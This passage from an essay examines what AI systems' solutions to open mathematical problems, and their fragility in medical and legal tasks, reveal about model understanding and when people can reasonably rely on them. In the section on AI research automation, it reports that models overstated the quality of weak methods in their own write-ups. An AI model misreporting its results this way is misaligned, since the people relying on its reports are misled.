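Most of what researchers know about the procedures inside language models comes from small ones. The largest models provide a different kind of evidence, because they now solve problems that no person had solved. A model that answers an exam question correctly may have been trained on that question or a very similar one, but a model that proves what mathematicians had failed to prove for decades can't be repeating a proof from its training text.

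### What a new answer rules out

A model that solves an unsolved problem can't have memorized the answer, but it may not have needed much understanding to find it. The mathematician Tao (2026) points out that anyone can produce open problems at will, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, and that solving most of them would teach us nothing. EQUATION, the formula for falling distances, also gives answers nobody has written down, using only one rule. Solving a problem shows a broad grasp of a subject only if the solution requires ideas from several parts of it.

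Some hard problems mainly test whether a solver can carry out a known method for long enough. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes one such problem, which von Hippel, a former physicist, set as a challenge for AI companies. He chose a calculation that researchers knew how to do in principle but that seemed too large to finish. Claude completed it within a month. Small errors can add up over many steps, so Claude must have made very few or caught the ones it made. The result is better evidence that Claude can carry out a known method reliably than that it can come up with new ideas.

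We also need to know how many attempts came before a success. If a model has a chance p of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt, its chance of finding at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 99.3%. A proof-checking program can then pick out the correct proof. Even a 1% success rate needs explaining, since random text would practically never contain a proof of a famous theorem. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, solving an open problem is evidence of depth, because the model must contain good mathematical procedures. It is much weaker evidence of hold, which depends on how reliably the model uses those procedures.

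### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which move the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. A subspace is *invariant* if the operator never moves a point out of it. For example, the operator that sends (x, y) to (2x, 3y) keeps every point of the horizontal axis on that axis. With complex numbers and finitely many dimensions, every operator has at least one invariant line, which helps mathematicians break complicated operators into simpler pieces.

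A Hilbert space can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. The question was whether every bounded operator on such a space (one that stretches lengths by no more than some fixed factor) has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) traces the problem's history. In 1954, Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved that the answer is yes for an important class of operators. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without such subspaces in more general spaces. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes, but withdrew their proof after a gap was found within days.

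Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace. This required ruling out infinitely many possible subspaces, which the proof does by assuming that one of them is invariant and deriving a contradiction. Anthropic released a version of the proof that a computer can check, and Go Check Yourself confirmed it with three separate checkers in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

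How Claude found the operator is better evidence about its understanding than the answer is. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, while working on the problem on 5 November, Claude read a construction from an October result by OpenAI. That result concerned *hyperinvariant* subspaces, which every operator that commutes with the original one also preserves. (Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result.) An operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have invariant ones.

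OpenAI's construction assembles an operator T from blocks and separates them with projections that commute with T. A projection P sends every point into some subspace. If P commutes with T, then for every point x

T(Px) = P(Tx)

The right-hand side lies in the subspace belonging to P, so T never moves a point out of that subspace. OpenAI's method therefore guarantees such a subspace, which Claude had to avoid. Claude replaced the separation with small changes that link copies of the same block, and had a proof by 14 November.

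This is hard to explain as a collection of unconnected skills. Claude kept the part of the method that helped and replaced the part that made a solution impossible, which requires some grasp of what each part does. Claude also relied heavily on earlier work, since it started from a construction that was only weeks old. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too, so this doesn't count against understanding, but it does mean that Claude had less left to do than the age of the problem suggests.

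### Thirty-two problems in six months

A single proof could be a lucky success in an area that happens to suit the model. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

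If most of these results had been counterexamples, they might have come from a fast search for unusual objects. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, held that certain systems of polynomials can always be reversed by other polynomials. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in July 2026. Anyone can verify a counterexample to this conjecture by calculating one determinant and showing that the system sends two different points to the same place, so a solver could in principle find one by trying many candidates, with little idea of why one works.

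The overall figures don't support this explanation. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Most of the AI results were therefore of other kinds, such as proofs of general statements, which a model can't produce by trying candidates one by one. A counterexample can also require a general proof, as Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem did.

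Some results also show the same method working in distant areas. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to many open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from the study of long-run averages in changing systems. OpenAI's proofs used Sauer's technique on two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". The model could have learned the technique from his papers, but it couldn't have learned there that the technique would solve these two problems. This is a considerable advance on the results from the grid puzzles, where small models often failed to combine rules they had just seen.

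A count of solved problems doesn't show how many the models tried and failed to solve. The models also didn't always work alone. djbinder includes results by people who had a lot of help from AI, and credits the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Alpöge working with unreleased Claude models. For some of these results, the system that understands the mathematics may be a model and an expert together.

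In an earlier attempt on the same problem, much may have depended on a small human contribution. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that certain points, the zeros of a particular function, all lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt that failed to prove this but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line. Claude at first doubted its own finding and reached the final result only after some encouraging prompts. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned from its training text that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited. Encouragement contains no mathematics, so Claude apparently already had the ability but lacked the confidence to use it. Its hold on that ability was weak, although in this case the weakness only delayed the result.

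### Solving and understanding

Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but object that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight because people needed that insight to find it. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the proof and connecting it to other work, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook.

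Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives an example of gaining understanding without solving anything, which a benchmark of solved problems would not measure. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are both 6. He discovered that repeatedly taking the gaps between nth powers always leads to a constant gap of n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

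DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. They argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that nobody can do this for so many dense proofs at once. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for explanations that show why an idea is natural to try.

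These arguments are mainly about what people understand after a model solves a problem. The declaration doesn't claim that the model understands nothing, and a model with a systematic grasp of the subject could produce a proof that nobody has absorbed. The declaration's distinction still suggests a better test of models. After a model proves a theorem, researchers could ask it which step would fail without a certain assumption, or whether the method also settles a slightly different problem. A model that understood the proof should answer these questions well. Claude's change to OpenAI's construction is evidence of this sort, but it is only one case.

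The mathematician Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, warns against setting the standard too high. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages. Nobody has a complete grasp of mathematics. The useful comparison is therefore between the connections a model can make and those a good mathematician can make.

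### Weak results in nearby work

If models had one general research ability, success in mathematics should carry over to neighbouring fields. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an October 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, tested this by asking models to invent a training method for AI systems as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. Two of the models had never seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

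Claude Fable 5 also found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Differences between the two tasks could explain the contrast without any lack of understanding. Alpöge guided the model's work on the conjecture, and a proposed counterexample is quick to check, whereas each test of a training method costs money and gives a noisy result. But both models also described weak methods as better than they were when they wrote up their results. Poor feedback can't fully explain this, because they had the data from their experiments.

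Two newer models came closer to the human result, though neither matched it. Both had already been exposed to the method, so their scores are poor evidence that they could have invented it. The same problem would affect any later test on the Jacobian conjecture, now that the counterexample is public.

Models have also done badly at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better in each. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

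The experts' choices are judgments that can't be proved like theorems, and the experts agree with each other only imperfectly, so a model that disagrees with them could sometimes be right. Still, newer models have not clearly improved on this test, while AI results in mathematics improved enormously over the same period. That would be surprising if success in both areas depended on one underlying ability.

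Researchers call this unevenness *jagged intelligence*. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who summed it up as "it works when it works". He meant older models, from the time of OpenAI's o1, and the particular failures have changed since then. But a strong result in one field is still a poor guide to performance in another.

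### Medicine

Doctors and patients usually can't run a program to check a diagnosis, so they need a model that uses its knowledge reliably, even when a case is described messily.

AI now does much better than general physicians on difficult diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system and the physicians worked through simulated cases in which they had to decide what questions to ask and what tests to order. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

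The physicians were generalists, who would normally refer such difficult patients to a specialist, so the comparison doesn't show that the system beats the best available doctor. It is still strong evidence of medical competence, because choosing the next test requires more than matching a description to a disease. The gap was smaller on ordinary cases, which is a reason not to use the headline figure to estimate how much better AI would be in everyday practice.

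Older studies tested whether models still answer medical questions correctly after changes that shouldn't matter. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice exam questions with "None of the other answers". The medical facts stayed the same, but a model could no longer succeed by recognising a familiar answer and had to identify every other option as wrong. After a clinician checked the questions, 68 remained.

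All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 9 percentage points, o3-mini about 16 and Llama 3.3 70B about 38. The two models that write out their reasoning before they answer lost the least, which suggests that the others relied more on recognition. However, rejecting every option is also harder than choosing a good one, and exam questions often ask for the *most likely* diagnosis, which can make the second-best option look correct once the best is removed. We would need doctors' results on the same questions for comparison.

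Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed the style of patients' messages but not the clinical details. Some versions had typos or extra spaces, some used uncertain or dramatic language, and others changed or removed the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4, then judged whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit, or get further resources such as a test. The changes made the models about 7–9% more likely to recommend managing at home.

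This is more worrying than random variation of the same size, because the errors tend to leave a sick person untreated. People who write anxiously or make many spelling mistakes would also face the risk more often than others. Some changes were more relevant than others, since a doctor might reasonably take "I think it might hurt a bit" as a sign of milder pain, while an extra space between two words has no such meaning.

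All the models in these two studies are now old, so the figures don't show how often a current system would make the same mistakes. They also don't contradict Microsoft's result, because a system can be excellent at working through a clearly presented case and still respond badly to a frightened patient's description of one. To find out whether MAI-DxO has this weakness, researchers would have to test it on the same cases described in different patients' words.

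### Law

The wording of a question matters more directly in law, because courts often have to decide what ordinary people would take a phrase to mean. In 2024, the American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", an issue in an insurance dispute. He suggested that LLMs could help courts find the ordinary meaning of words, since they learn from so much ordinary writing.

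Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not Ready for the Bench*, tested this proposal by asking models how legal language applies to given facts and varying the format of the question. Someone who says a policy covers a flood should also disagree with the statement that it doesn't. The models' conclusions often changed radically with the format. Their agreement with human judgments was weak to moderate and varied a good deal across models and versions of the question. Choi (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, also found that models' interpretations were highly sensitive to phrasing.

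Some of this variation may be unrelated to phrasing. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave models the facts and both sides' arguments from 500 disputes in real cases, and asked which party should win, repeating each question in identical words. The answers sometimes changed, even with the models set to choose the most probable token every time. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to about a tenth of the questions, GPT-4o to more than two-fifths and Gemini 1.5 to about half.

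These models are also several generations old, and the questions were hard ones that human judges may disagree on. If the arguments on both sides are nearly equal, a model whose answer changes between runs doesn't necessarily understand the law any worse than a judge who consistently picks one side. The better answer would be that the case is close. A lawyer who asks once and gets a firm answer can't tell that another run would have favoured the other party.

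## Why trust depends on how a model understands

A lawyer who gets a firm answer from a model, or a doctor who gets a diagnosis, must decide whether to act on it, often without being able to check it first. They then have to rely partly on how well the model has done in other cases. Whether those cases are a good guide to this one depends on how the model produced its answers.

### Reliance and trust

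Philosophers distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them. In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier mentions Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his routine rather than his concern for them. Trust in Baier's sense includes confidence in someone's goodwill.

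Whether anyone can trust a computer in this sense is controversial. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, sets aside the moral side of trust and treats trusting an algorithm as accepting its output as enough reason to believe something. He imagines a hospital algorithm designed to maximise profit that happens to give good diagnoses. A patient could reasonably believe its diagnosis of a broken wrist without thinking that it was on their side.

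In the argument that trust depends on understanding, "trust" need only mean reliance, which is acting on an output without checking it independently. The argument is about when someone has good reason to do that. A model could deserve this kind of trust without having goodwill or any other attitude.

### From past cases to a new one

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today and you still have the machine tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good. A good cup that an unreliable machine made by luck is much weaker evidence that the next will be good.

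Likewise, a model's past successes are evidence about a new case only if whatever produced them will also operate in that case. As Queloz and Beckmann put it, trust in a model's competence on a new case needs something that persists across cases.

Although a model's weights stay the same from one question to the next, they contain many mechanisms, and different ones can control different answers. Similarly, a café might have one good espresso machine and one bad one, and the staff might choose between them by a rule that customers don't know. If 95% of past cups were good, the staff must usually have used the good machine, but a customer who orders something unusual still can't tell which machine will make it.

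The argument requires a reason to think that the good machine will make the next cup, but the customer doesn't have to be certain of it or know how espresso machines work.

### Trying to do without the word "understanding"

Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor whose model has suggested a diagnosis for a puzzling patient. She wants to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are connected or is only repeating medical language. Some critics would tell her to drop the question because they think LLMs never understand anything. Queloz and Beckmann then imagine her taking this advice and trying to decide whether to trust the diagnosis without asking whether the model understands it.

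She could describe the model's calculations in purely mathematical terms, but that description would be just as true when the diagnosis is absurd, so it wouldn't help her tell good answers from bad ones. Calling the process "pattern-matching" wouldn't help either, because she would still have to separate patterns that reflect causes and effects in the disease from patterns in how words tend to appear together. That is very close to the distinction between understanding and parroting that she was trying to avoid.

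She could ask more specific questions about how the model reached its answer, but each of them matches something that philosophers have said understanding is:

- Would the diagnosis change if the facts that cause the disease changed? Causal accounts such as Woodward's treat this as the mark of understanding.
- Would it survive irrelevant changes, and would the model also succeed on new cases? Other accounts treat understanding as this kind of ability.
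- Does it fit what the model says about the disease's course, complications and treatment? This is understanding as a grasp of connections.
- Has the model found a rule that covers many cases? This is understanding as unification, which Freeborn measures by compression.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who tries to separate trustworthy from untrustworthy outputs without the concept of understanding ends up reintroducing it, perhaps under another name. They call this the *reintroduction argument*.

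The argument isn't conclusive, because some ways of sorting reliable answers from unreliable ones have little to do with understanding. Suppose the model attaches a probability to each diagnosis, and nine in ten of those it rates at 90% turn out to be right. The doctor could act on the confident answers and ignore the rest. But nine in ten is an average over many patients, and the model's confidence may be less accurate for unusual ones. She could also order a laboratory test that settles the diagnosis. She wouldn't need to rely on the model then, so the argument is strongest when no such test is available.

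Critics who dislike the word "understanding" because it suggests a conscious mind can say "structure-tracking" instead without losing anything the doctor needs. But if they treat all of a model's answers as the same kind of pattern-matching, they can't explain why she should act on some of them and not others.

### Which past cases are similar

The obvious alternative is to look at the model's record on similar patients, but it is hard to decide which patients are similar. Vandenburgh mentions the extreme case of a disease that only 2% of patients have. A program that always answered "no" would be right for 98% of patients but wrong for every patient who has the disease.

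A less extreme example shows the doctor's problem. Suppose a model has diagnosed 1,000 patients and got 950 right:

| | Patients | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Rare diseases | 100 | 59 | 59% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The model is right 99% of the time if her patient has a common disease and 59% of the time if the disease is rare, but she is asking it because she doesn't know which disease the patient has. The overall figure of 95% is probably too optimistic, since a patient who puzzles a doctor is more likely than average to have something rare. If she thinks a common disease and a rare one are equally likely, she should expect the model to be right about 79% of the time.

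She could instead match patients by what she can observe, such as symptoms and test results. Even twenty findings, each present or absent, can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways, so a record of 1,000 patients will seldom contain an exact match. She has to ignore some findings, and which ones she can safely ignore depends on the disease.

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, and it also arises with human specialists. Fragile competence makes it worse, because two patients can be alike medically and still be different cases for the model. Their messages might differ only in style, such as in the typos that Gourabathina and colleagues added to patients' messages. A doctor who knew exactly which disease her patient had could still judge the model by the wrong past cases, because she wouldn't know that the spelling mattered. She has at least a rough idea of what makes a case difficult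 for a human colleague, for the same reason that exams made for people tend to work on people.

### Results without explanations

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that when people ask to see inside an algorithm, they usually want something else, such as a justification for its decisions or an assurance that it doesn't discriminate. There may be other ways to get this. For example, a hospital could look for discrimination by comparing the model's error rates for men and women. Krishnan's position is more careful than the one Queloz and Beckmann attribute to her, which is that we needn't worry much about how a model gets good results.

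She also doubts that explaining a network's inner workings would justify its answers. Pedeferri's summary, also titled *Against Interpretability* (2021), quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing.

This is a good point about justification, but a causal account can still show how far a model's track record applies to new cases. For example, one version of GPT-2 sorted film reviews partly by actors' names. Knowing this gives no reason to think that a particular review is positive, but it shows which reviews the model is likely to get wrong.

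Krishnan is right, however, that users don't have to look inside the model. They could discover the same shortcut by swapping the names and seeing the verdicts change. Whether the model deserves trust depends on what produces its answers, but users can get evidence about that by testing its behavior.

Medicine provides a stronger form of the objection. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have sometimes led to harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible to stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Researchers stopped another trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who were given high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting cancer and dying more often than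 those who weren't. If careful testing is a better guide than explanation, patients may die when a hospital rejects the more accurate of two models because nobody can explain it.

Defenders of this view would approve a model for particular tasks, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, rather than have hospitals trust it on its overall score. A 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues shows why the task matters. A network had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was accurate, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but it would have been dangerous as a guide to which patients could safely go home.

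The comparison with drugs is persuasive, but it also supports the argument from new cases. Aspirin's record is a good guide because each tablet contains the same molecule, which acts on the body in much the same way whether or not the doctor knows how. A trial can therefore be informative before anyone has identified how the drug works. Drugs can also fail unexpectedly. Researchers discovered by accident, for example, that grapefruit juice raises the level of some drugs in the blood. But aspirin works the same way however the doctor words the prescription, whereas a model's answer may depend on how the patient is described, and there are far more ways to describe a patient than to swallow a tablet.

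The comparison therefore fits a system that reads one kind of scan in a fixed format better than it fits an LLM, which accepts any text on any subject. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem in medicine to the extent that it may stop a model from working on new patients or keep doctors from using the model to make good decisions.

### Reliable processes

A more general reply comes from *reliabilism*, Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The person doesn't need to know how the process works, which is why we can reasonably believe a thermometer's reading even if we couldn't build a thermometer.

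Durán and Formanek apply the theory to computer simulations, which involve far more steps than anyone could check. On their view, which they call *computational reliabilism*, scientists are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. Unlike the original theory, theirs also asks scientists to give reasons for thinking so. They list four sources of reliability:

- The program solves its equations correctly, and its results match measurements of the real system.
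- Models built in different ways give the same result.
- Similar methods have a history of success.
- Experts have contributed their knowledge.

The theory depends on a condition that is hard to apply to fragile models. Durán and Formanek write that a process reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, "all things being equal". The designers of a climate simulation usually have some idea of what counts as similar, because they know which equations it uses and when those equations hold. A doctor using an LLM may think two prompts are equivalent even though an extra space in one of them changes the answer.

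*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and makes it more demanding. Durán defines reliability as a tendency to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, so a good record isn't enough by itself, and accuracy isn't either. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing would give. Durán denies that this could justify believing that someone is a criminal, because the network has no connection to what is known about crime. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, but the network used only faces.

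Durán also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only *locally*. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had reported successes in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgment of local doctors. The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but the results show that people can be misled when they rely on a system's record from another place. A fragile LLM may be reliable for one wording of a question but not for another, and that difference is much harder to notice than a change of country.

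With these additions, reliabilism is much closer to Queloz and Beckmann's view. They expect a model to tend to be right over a range of cases when sound circuitry controls its answers. Durán still objects that justifying an output by pointing to the functions that produced it is circular. This objection works against Wu and Zhang, who could show which facial features their network used without showing that those features were related to crime. It works less well against someone who compares a model's internal connections with what doctors have independently learned about a disease.

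Vandenburgh thinks even a reliable process may not deserve trust. In his main example, a hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, taking the positive and negative images from different sources. The sources differ in how much space they show above patients' shoulders, and the model uses this difference as a clue. Even if it is usually right, its answers depend partly on how patients happened to be positioned. He compares such cases to reading the time from a stopped clock when it happens to be correct.

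Vandenburgh concludes that a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to *know* that its outputs are correct. On a popular account, knowledge requires that a belief could not easily have been wrong. Requiring knowledge before relying on a model seems too strict, since doctors often have to act on probabilities. But the requirement does exclude lucky correct answers, which still count towards a model's accuracy. If a model gives a doctor the right diagnosis but would have given the wrong one had she listed the symptoms in a different order, she was lucky, and her success is a poor reason to expect the next answer to be right.

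### What one answer suggests about the next

Most people who use a model never see a careful record of its performance. They try a few questions and infer what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these inferences. They point out that a model's performance in use depends on which questions people give it:

performance in use = Σₓ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

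Here h(x | f) is the share of model f's use that goes to question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A better model can do worse on this measure if its successes lead people to use it more for questions it answers incorrectly.

In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students normally learn first. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. A user who sees that the first model can do only arithmetic gives it just the arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus may reasonably assume that it can also do the single-variable kind, give it all 300 questions and get 100 wrong answers. The second model can do more than the first, but its accuracy in use is 67% instead of 100%.

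Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise by asking them how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, showing them how it had answered a different question, and then asking again. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. For example, people who learned that a model had answered a question about a TV sitcom didn't usually change their minds about whether it could do arithmetic. A wrong answer was more likely to change their expectations than a right one.

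Some of the inferences people made from a model's answers were reasonable but wrong. In one question, footballers swap positions several times, and the model has to say where one of them ends up. People who saw a correct answer became more confident that the model would correctly answer a nearly identical question with different starting positions. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, answered the first question correctly but got the second wrong.

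Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict people's expectations and compared these with the results of eight LLMs. Each prediction earned a score of

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the LLM answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the person's expected probability of a correct answer, and α is the importance of doubting wrong answers. They divided the total by the highest score possible. With α = 1, which suits someone who would use a model whenever it was more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 did best, at 0.569. With α = 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, it did worst, at 0.379. The best score at this setting was 0.392, from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model.

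Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes do serious harm, because they lead people to expect too much. The calculus example shows that this is possible, but the experiment is weaker evidence that it happens. The scores at the strict setting are very close together and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. They also depend almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers, so GPT-4 gets little credit for giving fewer of them. The result suggests that people would be slightly less suspicious of GPT-4's mistakes, but not that GPT-4 would cause more harm overall.

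The participants also saw only one answer at a time and were not told which model gave it, whereas regular users can learn a model's habits. All the models are now old, but the tests by Kelly and colleagues show that the kind of mistake Llama 2 made still occurs.

Chacón Sartori gives a reason to doubt that a model's explanations will warn users when an answer is unreliable. He uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between explanations that are "lovely", meaning elegant and satisfying, and those that are likely to be true. Training rewards text that people find compelling, so a model's explanations may become lovelier without becoming more accurate. Lovelier explanations could then make people more confident in wrong answers. His experiments didn't measure users' confidence, so this is more a plausible risk than a finding.

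### Errors that users cannot anticipate

An error rate shows how often a model fails but not whether its users can tell when it will. Suppose two models each misdiagnose 50 patients in 1,000. One is wrong about all 50 patients with tropical infections and right about everyone else, and its developer warns doctors about this. The other makes errors across many diseases, and whether it gets a patient wrong depends on small details in how someone described the case.

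A doctor using the model with the known weakness can send patients who have recently been in the tropics to a specialist and rely on the model for most of the others. With the fragile model, she can't tell which patients are likely to be misdiagnosed, so she would have to check all 1,000 diagnoses to be sure of catching the 50 mistakes. At ten minutes per check, that would take about 167 hours, compared with a little over eight hours to check only 50.

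People make unexpected mistakes too, but their colleagues know many of the warning signs. Hospitals can limit surgeons' hours because they know that tired people make errors. A junior doctor who doesn't know what to do will often hesitate or ask for help. A fragile model may give its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones. A typo in a patient's message may be enough to cause a wrong diagnosis, and few doctors would see the typo as a reason to check more carefully.

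Systematic understanding helps because it gives users a reason to expect success beyond the cases already tested. But other things also make a system safe to rely on. LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, has no systematic understanding, yet anyone can see which times it covers. An engineer who needs the distance for exactly two seconds is better off with the table than with a model that contains the right formula but sometimes answers with a crude guess instead.

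## Criteria for relying on a model

Whether to check an answer depends on what an error would cost, what a check would cost and how likely an error is. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs 100, a check costs 5, and a check always finds the error. If an answer has a chance e of being wrong, leaving it unchecked costs 100 × e on average, so checking pays whenever

100 × e > 5

which means whenever e is above 5%. At an error rate of 2%, an unchecked answer costs 2 on average, so a check would waste money. At 20%, it costs 20, four times the price of a check.

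Suppose a firm asks a model 1,000 questions, of which 900 are familiar to the model and 100 are unfamiliar. The model gets 2% of the familiar questions wrong and 20% of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Cost of errors | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 3,800 | 0 | 3,800 |
| Check everything | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Check only unfamiliar questions | 1,800 | 500 | 2,300 |

A firm that knew only the overall error rate of 3.8% would check nothing and pay 1,500 more than a firm that could recognise the unfamiliar questions. The break-even rate is lower when errors cost more. If an error costs 10,000, checking pays at any error rate above 0.05%. The break-even rate doubles if a check finds only half of the errors. A good criterion for reliance helps people tell whether a particular answer's chance of error is above or below the break-even rate.

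### Four questions about the inside of a model

Queloz and Beckmann turn their account of understanding into four questions for anyone who can study a model's internal workings. The way Llama adds months, which Feucht and colleagues traced, shows what the answers might look like:

- *Presence.* Does the model contain sound circuitry for the task? Llama has a group of 28 neurons that does most of the addition.
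- *Recruitment.* Does that circuitry reliably become active when a case calls for it? In Llama, the same neurons are at work on sums, months, weekdays and hours.
- *Control.* Does the model apply the circuitry correctly, and does the result determine the answer? With months, it often doesn't, because Llama can find the right total and then fail to turn it into a month.
- *Scope.* For which cases, and under which conditions, do the other three answers hold? The researchers tested only questions that count forwards.

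These answers are more useful than an overall score. Because most of Llama's errors came when the count ran past December, a user could rely on it for counts that stay within one year and check the rest.

The conditions of use include how many reasoning tokens the model is allowed to write. A model that passes a test with a high limit may fail the same questions if a company later lowers the limit to save money.

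Researchers can answer the four questions for one type of task at a time, without reverse-engineering the whole model. But for most of the leading models, only the developer has the access this requires. Queloz and Beckmann point out that developers increasingly include such evidence in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. They imagine cards that one day certify that sound circuitry governs a model's work on particular tasks. The tools aren't yet reliable enough for this, and buyers would have to trust the developer's claims about its own product unless outside inspectors also had access.

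### Tests from the outside

People who can't look inside a model can test its behaviour instead. Queloz and Beckmann suggest four kinds of test, which a doctor could apply to a model that has diagnosed preeclampsia, the dangerous condition of pregnancy:

- *New cases.* She can describe recent patients of her own, whose diagnoses she now knows and whose records the model has never seen.
- *Changes that should not matter.* She can list the symptoms in a different order or use the patient's own words, and the diagnosis should stay the same.
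- *Changes that should matter.* If she changes the patient to a man with the same symptoms, the model should drop preeclampsia.
- *Agreement between explaining and doing.* She can ask which findings separate preeclampsia from a disorder of the bile system, and then see whether the model uses those findings to tell two patients apart.

She needs both kinds of change, because a model that said "preeclampsia" whatever she typed would pass every test with irrelevant ones.

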